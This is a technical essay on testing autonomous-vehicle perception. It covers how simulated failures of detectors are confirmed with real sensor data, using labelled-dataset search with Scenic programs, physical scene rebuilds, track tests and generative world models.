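Given these limits, one might prefer to rely on real driving, which includes features nobody thought to list and conditions at their true frequencies. The difficulty is the amount of driving required. The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for automated vehicles that provide services comparable to existing ones. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about

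3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving 10 hours a day would need more than eight years. If engineers changed the software substantially during that time, the earlier hours would say less about the new version.

The main case for structured variation is that a tester can run the red-light scenario 2,000 times in a simulator. If the scenario occurs once in 100,000 right turns, encountering it that often on the road would take 200 million turns. The tester can also repeat every variant after a software update and change one feature to find out why the system failed. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, adds that driving scenarios test a system's performance regardless of its design or technology. A tester could therefore use the same scenarios for two systems with different sensors, though a test with only camera images would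 be useful only for a system that has a camera.

Testing many variants doesn't provide the same evidence as driving on the road. One million hours on the road without a death would support an upper limit of three deaths per million hours. That is 30 times higher than the Commission's figure, but it covers every cause of death possible under those driving conditions, including causes nobody had thought of. A million variants provide no such limit for causes that the program can't represent.

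I think the reply is right about overall risk, but the variants are still just as useful for finding and fixing known weaknesses. For a rare condition that the tester can describe, simulation provides far more evidence than a fleet could collect in a reasonable time. Road driving is better at revealing conditions that are missing from the program. If a fleet car fails to detect a vehicle with a bicycle on the back, engineers can add the bicycle to the simulator and vary it. They should then check how often such vehicles occur before estimating a failure rate from the results.

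## Whether simulated failures occur with real sensor data

SqueezeDet's scores in the Scenic experiment come entirely from game images, so they do not show how it would perform on photographs. A detector in a real car is usually trained on camera images, and it may respond differently to a rendered image of the same scene. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

Differences between rendered and real images can cause two kinds of error. A spurious failure occurs only in rendered images. For example, a game may draw the reflections on a car's rear window too sharply, and the detector may mistake one of them for a second car. Retraining the detector to remove this error does not improve its performance on the road. A hidden failure occurs with a real camera but not in the simulator. For example, low sun can scatter inside a real lens and wash out a car that the simulator draws clearly.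 Hidden failures are more dangerous because the tester sees only a correct result.

| | Fails on real data | Passes on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | confirmed failure | spurious failure |
| Passes in simulation | hidden failure | confirmed pass |

Rechecking only the simulated failures can reveal which ones are spurious, but it cannot find failures that occur only with real data. To find those, a tester also has to recheck scenes that the detector passed in simulation, or start from failures in real recordings and rebuild them in the simulator.

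### Searching real images for a simulated failure

Rebuilding scenes on real roads takes a lot of work. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching labelled recordings instead, since they may already contain a similar scene.

The tester first writes the failure as a Scenic program. The coordinates in the original program fit only the game's map, so the tester has to describe what seemed to matter, such as a close car seen at an angle. In the syntax of Scenic 3, that could look like this:

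```
ego = new Car on road,
    facing Range(-15, 15) deg relative to roadDirection

target = new Car offset by (Range(-5, 5), Range(5, 12)),
    apparently facing Range(20, 35) deg
```

The next step is to decide which real images match. Each image in the dataset needs a label that lists the objects in it and their features, and a map of the place. A label *l* matches the program if the program can generate some scene *l′*, and each object *o* in *l′* has its own counterpart C(*o*) in *l*, such that

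value of *f* for *o* in *l′* = value of *f* for C(*o*) in *l*

for every feature *f* that both the program and the label contain. The real image may show additional objects, so a program with two cars can match a street with five.

A comparison with real data can only test features that the data's labels record. The labels in nuScenes, the dataset that Kim and colleagues searched, give only an object's position, heading and class. A tester could use them to check whether close cars at an angle cause errors, but not whether the Dominator's shape or paint does, even though the car's model and colour had the largest effect at the original location.

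Under this definition, a scene matches a program if the program could generate it, however unlikely that is. As a result, a program that generates good images can be a poor query. Scenic's default heading points a car exactly along the road, which real cars almost never do, so a query with that default would match hardly anything. Normally distributed noise makes a query match too much, because it gives every distance some probability. A car "10 metres away, with a standard deviation of one metre" also matches a car 40 metres away. Ranges with firm limits avoid both problems.

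The algorithm searches the dataset by turning the program into formulas for an SMT solver, software that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. One formula for the whole program would be too large, so the algorithm checks one feature at a time. For the program above, it checks whether the camera car's recorded position lies on the road, then whether its heading is within 15° of the road's direction. It then uses these recorded values to check the other car's position and heading, and checks any `require` conditions last. If a program places two cars relative to the same unspecified spot on the kerb, the algorithm checks both positions together, because one spot has to be consistent with both.

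The correspondence between real cars and cars in the program isn't known in advance, so the algorithm tries the possible assignments. If the program has three cars besides the ego car, an image with four candidates allows 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 assignments, and one with 30 candidates allows 24,360. The algorithm can skip many of these because once one car fails a check, every assignment that repeats the same error will fail too.

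Finally, the tester runs the detector on the matching images, scores it against the dataset's true boxes, and compares the result with its score on other real images. If the detector fails on 30% of the matches and 5% of the rest, the simulated finding has support. If the two rates are similar, the simulated failure was probably spurious, or it depended on a feature that the labels lack. Kim and colleagues describe this step as straightforward but did not carry it out, so their experiment tests the search but does not show whether any simulated failure occurs with real sensor data.

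### How well the search worked

The researchers took 700 nuScenes images from Boston, each with at most four objects, and wrote programs for five traffic situations. Three people searched the same images by hand, and the researchers kept the images that all three chose.

| Situation | Images chosen by all three people | Images returned by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction, facing the ego car or crossing its path | 42 | 58 |
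| Two vehicles crossing a junction | 5 | 7 |
| Ego car driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| A car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm returned every image that all three people had chosen, plus 20 others. Twelve of the 20 fit the description, but at least one person had missed each of them. The other eight, all from the pedestrian situation, were wrong because of inaccurate labels. For example, a label could put a pedestrian in the junction when the image showed them on a nearby pavement. Overall, 61 of the 69 returned images (88%) were right.

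The search took 7 to 40 minutes per situation and more than an hour for all five, while a person needed about an hour. The algorithm's advantage is therefore that it misses less and needs no attention while it runs.

With so few matches, a detector's results would often be inconclusive. If it passed all seven images of vehicles crossing a junction, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 35%, by the same 95% calculation as for clean runs in a simulator. With 58 images and no failures, the upper limit would be 5%. Frames from the same recording would lower the limit by less, because they show nearly the same scene.

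### Searching recordings that unfold over time

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to labelled time series, such as videos with a label for every frame. In one program, the ego car follows its lane until it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car, then changes lane. The program draws this distance at random between 1 and 15 metres.

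A recording matches the program if, over a chosen number of consecutive frames, the first frame fits the program's starting scene and every later manoeuvre is one the program allows at that moment. The algorithm turns each object's behaviour into a state machine, a set of states such as "follow lane" and "change lane" with conditions for moving between them. It steps through the frames and keeps only the states that agree with the recorded manoeuvres. At 20 metres from the stationary car, the ego car must still be following its lane. At 10 metres it may be following or changing lane, because the random distance at which it starts to change lane could be longer or shorter than that. If an object has no possible state left, the algorithm tries a later starting frame or a different assignment of objects.

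This method handles only part of Scenic. It accepts uniform choices, ranges, normal and truncated normal distributions, hard requirements, and most ways of placing and turning objects. Behaviours can run one after another, continue until a condition holds, or be interrupted, but they can't store values in variables, so they depend only on the current moment. For example, a tester can't search for a driver who waits until the car ahead has stood still for five seconds. The list of supported statements also omits `mutate` and soft requirements, so a tester would have to rewrite any program that uses them.

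Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm reports a match exactly when the labels match the program for the chosen number of frames, assuming that the state machines reproduce the program's behaviour correctly. The proof covers only the labels, so it does not guarantee that the video shows what the labels describe or that a detector will fail on it.

Wrong labels did cause errors in their test. nuScenes does not label manoeuvres, so the researchers added them with a prediction model. In one recording, the model's label for a car changed from a left turn to a right turn, although the car only turned left. The algorithm was right on 16 of 20 short videos, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, two general-purpose models from 2024. However, answers from those two models counted as correct only if they also identified the objects involved, and with 20 videos the gap between 16 and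 12 could be due to chance. The algorithm was much faster, but a query with eight objects exceeded its ten-second limit because eight objects can be assigned in 40,320 ways. As in 2021, the researchers did not run a perception model on the matches.

### When no recording matches

Neither the search nor the three people found a car cutting in from the right. Without a labelled example in the dataset, the simulated failure is unconfirmed, but this doesn't show that it is spurious. If none of 700 randomly chosen images shows a situation, the situation could still occur in up to 0.4% of such images.

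The tester can first loosen one condition at a time to check whether the query was too narrow. If raising the distance limit from 12 to 20 metres produces matches, the detector's results on them are still useful, but weaker evidence about cars within 12 metres.

If a search of the detector's training data finds no match, the detector may have failed in simulation because it had never seen the situation. Kim and colleagues suggest sending vehicles out to record such cases. Otherwise, the tester has to create the scene physically.

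### Rebuilding rendered scenes with physical objects

Leclerc and colleagues checked the findings of 3DB on a small scale. They built a virtual copy of a studio room, matching its shape, materials and lighting. They collected physical objects for which they had 3D models, such as a mug, a hammer and a sandal.

For each object, the researchers selected ten renderings, five that the ResNet-18 classifier had labelled correctly and five it had labelled wrongly. They recreated each one in the real room, using a phone app that overlaid the rendering on the live camera picture so that they could match the object's position and pose. They then photographed the result. The classifier was right on both the photograph and the rendering, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases.

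Half of the renderings were failures, so if the results on the renderings and the photographs were unrelated, they would have agreed 50% of the time, however accurate the classifier was on the photographs. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that most of the simulated failures also occurred on the photographs. Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl and the mug, than for the metallic hammer and drill. This matters for driving scenes because cars have shiny paint and a lot of glass.

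The same 85% would be much less reassuring for a detector that rarely fails in simulation. Suppose it fails on 2% of simulated scenes, and both its failures and its passes hold in reality 85% of the time. Confirmed failures would make up 1.7% of all scenes, and hidden failures, which pass in simulation but fail in reality, would make up 14.7%. The simulator would miss about nine tenths of the real failures. Clear passes may well be more reliable than this, but when simulated failures are rare, testers have to recheck many passes to learn about hidden failures.

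3DB's check also had favourable conditions, with one carefully copied room and no moving objects. A tester usually can't copy a whole street so closely.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They first built a virtual copy of part of the site from lidar and camera recordings. In every test, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian.

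About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests broke this rule. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated result held on the track in 62.5% of the runs for unsafe cases and 93.3% of the runs for safe ones. If simulation and track results were unrelated and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Because only eight runs tested unsafe cases, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths.

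The one unsafe run among the safe cases is a hidden failure. The car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. Two other runs of the same case were safe, so the difference may not come from the simulator alone. In another case, the smallest distance on the track ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs, partly because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

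To reduce the effect of this variation, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, with the dummy's actual timing. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two paths and counts one metre the same as one second. The real path differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11, while the repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4. One possible cause is that the simulator imprecisely modelled the road's slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

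The study is less informative about perception. The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to prediction and one to perception. In the perception failure, the software did not detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. The software detected obstacles with lidar, so the study doesn't test whether a camera detector's errors in simulation recur on the track. The study also compares outcomes rather than causes, even though a car can come too close because of its planner in simulation and because of its sensors on the track.

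Eight people needed half a day to set up the tests and another half day to do about 25 runs. Mixed reality can reduce this work by adding virtual elements, such as lane markings, to a real vehicle's view. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to compare simulated, mixed-reality and real runs of the same tests. The method compares camera images and lidar data using pixel and geometric similarity.

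### Editing recordings and redrawing simulated scenes

Several newer methods generate realistic sensor data without a test track. Neural rendering, for example, reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions and renders it from new positions. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) notes that purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the new route is too far from the recorded one, because the cameras did not record the missing parts.

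Reconstructed views can affect perception even when they are close to the real viewpoints. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a driving model trained only on real data. The model's map of its surroundings had a mean IoU of 46.0 on real views and a lower score on reconstructed ones. The researchers judged that this loss did not harm planning. But a tester who scores only perception would attribute the errors caused by reconstruction to the model.

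Other methods leave the geometry to a simulator and use a generative model only for the appearance. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a simulator tracks the road and other road users, and a world model (a generative model that predicts how a scene changes) generates the camera images. *GenieDrive* (2025) converts CARLA scenes into a three-dimensional grid that records which space is occupied over time, then generates video from the grid. It argues that simulated and real grids hardly differ, so unrealistic rendering causes most of the gap between simulated and real data.

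*DriveE2E* (2025) found that vehicle detection performance dropped between simulated and real data, mainly because of differences in the sensor data and less because of differences in the surroundings. It also notes similar drops between real datasets with different sensors, so a lower score on generated images does not necessarily mean that they look artificial.

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo presented in February 2026, builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, and can add or move other road users by editing the scene's layout. They can also change the location by converting an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes inpainting, which replaces a selected part of a video.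 A tester could use it to swap one vehicle and keep the rest of the recording.

### Whether labels survive the edit

In a Scenic program, any feature that the tester fixes stays fixed, but a generative model may alter features that the tester meant to keep. When the tester changes the weather to rain, the model might also change a car's colour, shift the car slightly or leave out a distant one. If a car moved or disappeared, its original box would be wrong, and any of these changes could lower the score independently of the rain. Even a faithful edit can make a label unfair. If dense fog completely hides a car, its box is still correct, but no camera detector could find the car.

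One way to check the labels is to regenerate real images without changing the scene and run a detector on the results. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) did this for the whole nuScenes validation set with a generator called Dream4Drive. On the generated images, a pre-trained detector reached 82% of its performance on the real ones. The researchers took this as evidence that the generator puts objects in the right places. But the 18% drop could come from badly placed objects, badly drawn ones, or the detector's sensitivity to harmless artefacts.

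*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) also tests whether detectors trained on real data respond to generated images as they do to real ones, because measures of image similarity can't show this. It reconstructs real scenes, renders them and makes the renderings more realistic. Measured against the original scenes, mAP was nearly 70% for one detector, DETR3D, and the nuScenes detection score, which also accounts for errors in position, size and heading, was above 76% for all the detectors.

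Losses of this size in an unchanged scene could easily exceed the effect a tester wants to measure, so the tester should compare each variant with an unchanged regeneration of the same scene. Suppose a detector finds 90% of cars in the real recording, 75% in the unchanged regeneration and 60% in generated rain. The best estimate of the effect of rain is then 15 percentage points, not 30. This assumes that the generator draws rainy scenes as accurately as dry ones, which people can check by drawing boxes around the cars in a sample of the variants.

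Better training results also do not show that simulated failures would occur with real sensor data. *NeuralSRender* (2026) redraws CARLA videos and trains a detector on them. On real images, this detector's AP was 19.4, compared with 16.7 for one trained on the original CARLA videos. When only depth guided the redrawing, AP fell to 14.7, so redrawing can also make training data worse. The gain to 19.4 shows that the redrawn videos are more useful for training, but a detector trained on real images could still fail on different cars in those videos than in reality.

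The figures for these generators come from their developers, and Waymo's announcement shows example videos without any measure of fidelity. An independent test could use recordings of the same street in dry weather and in rain. The testers would generate a rainy version of the dry recording, then run the same detector on it and on the real rainy recording. The two recordings would contain different cars, so the testers would have to compare failure rates for cars of similar size and distance. A higher rate in the generated rain would suggest that the generator causes spurious failures, and a lower rate would suggest that it hides real ones.
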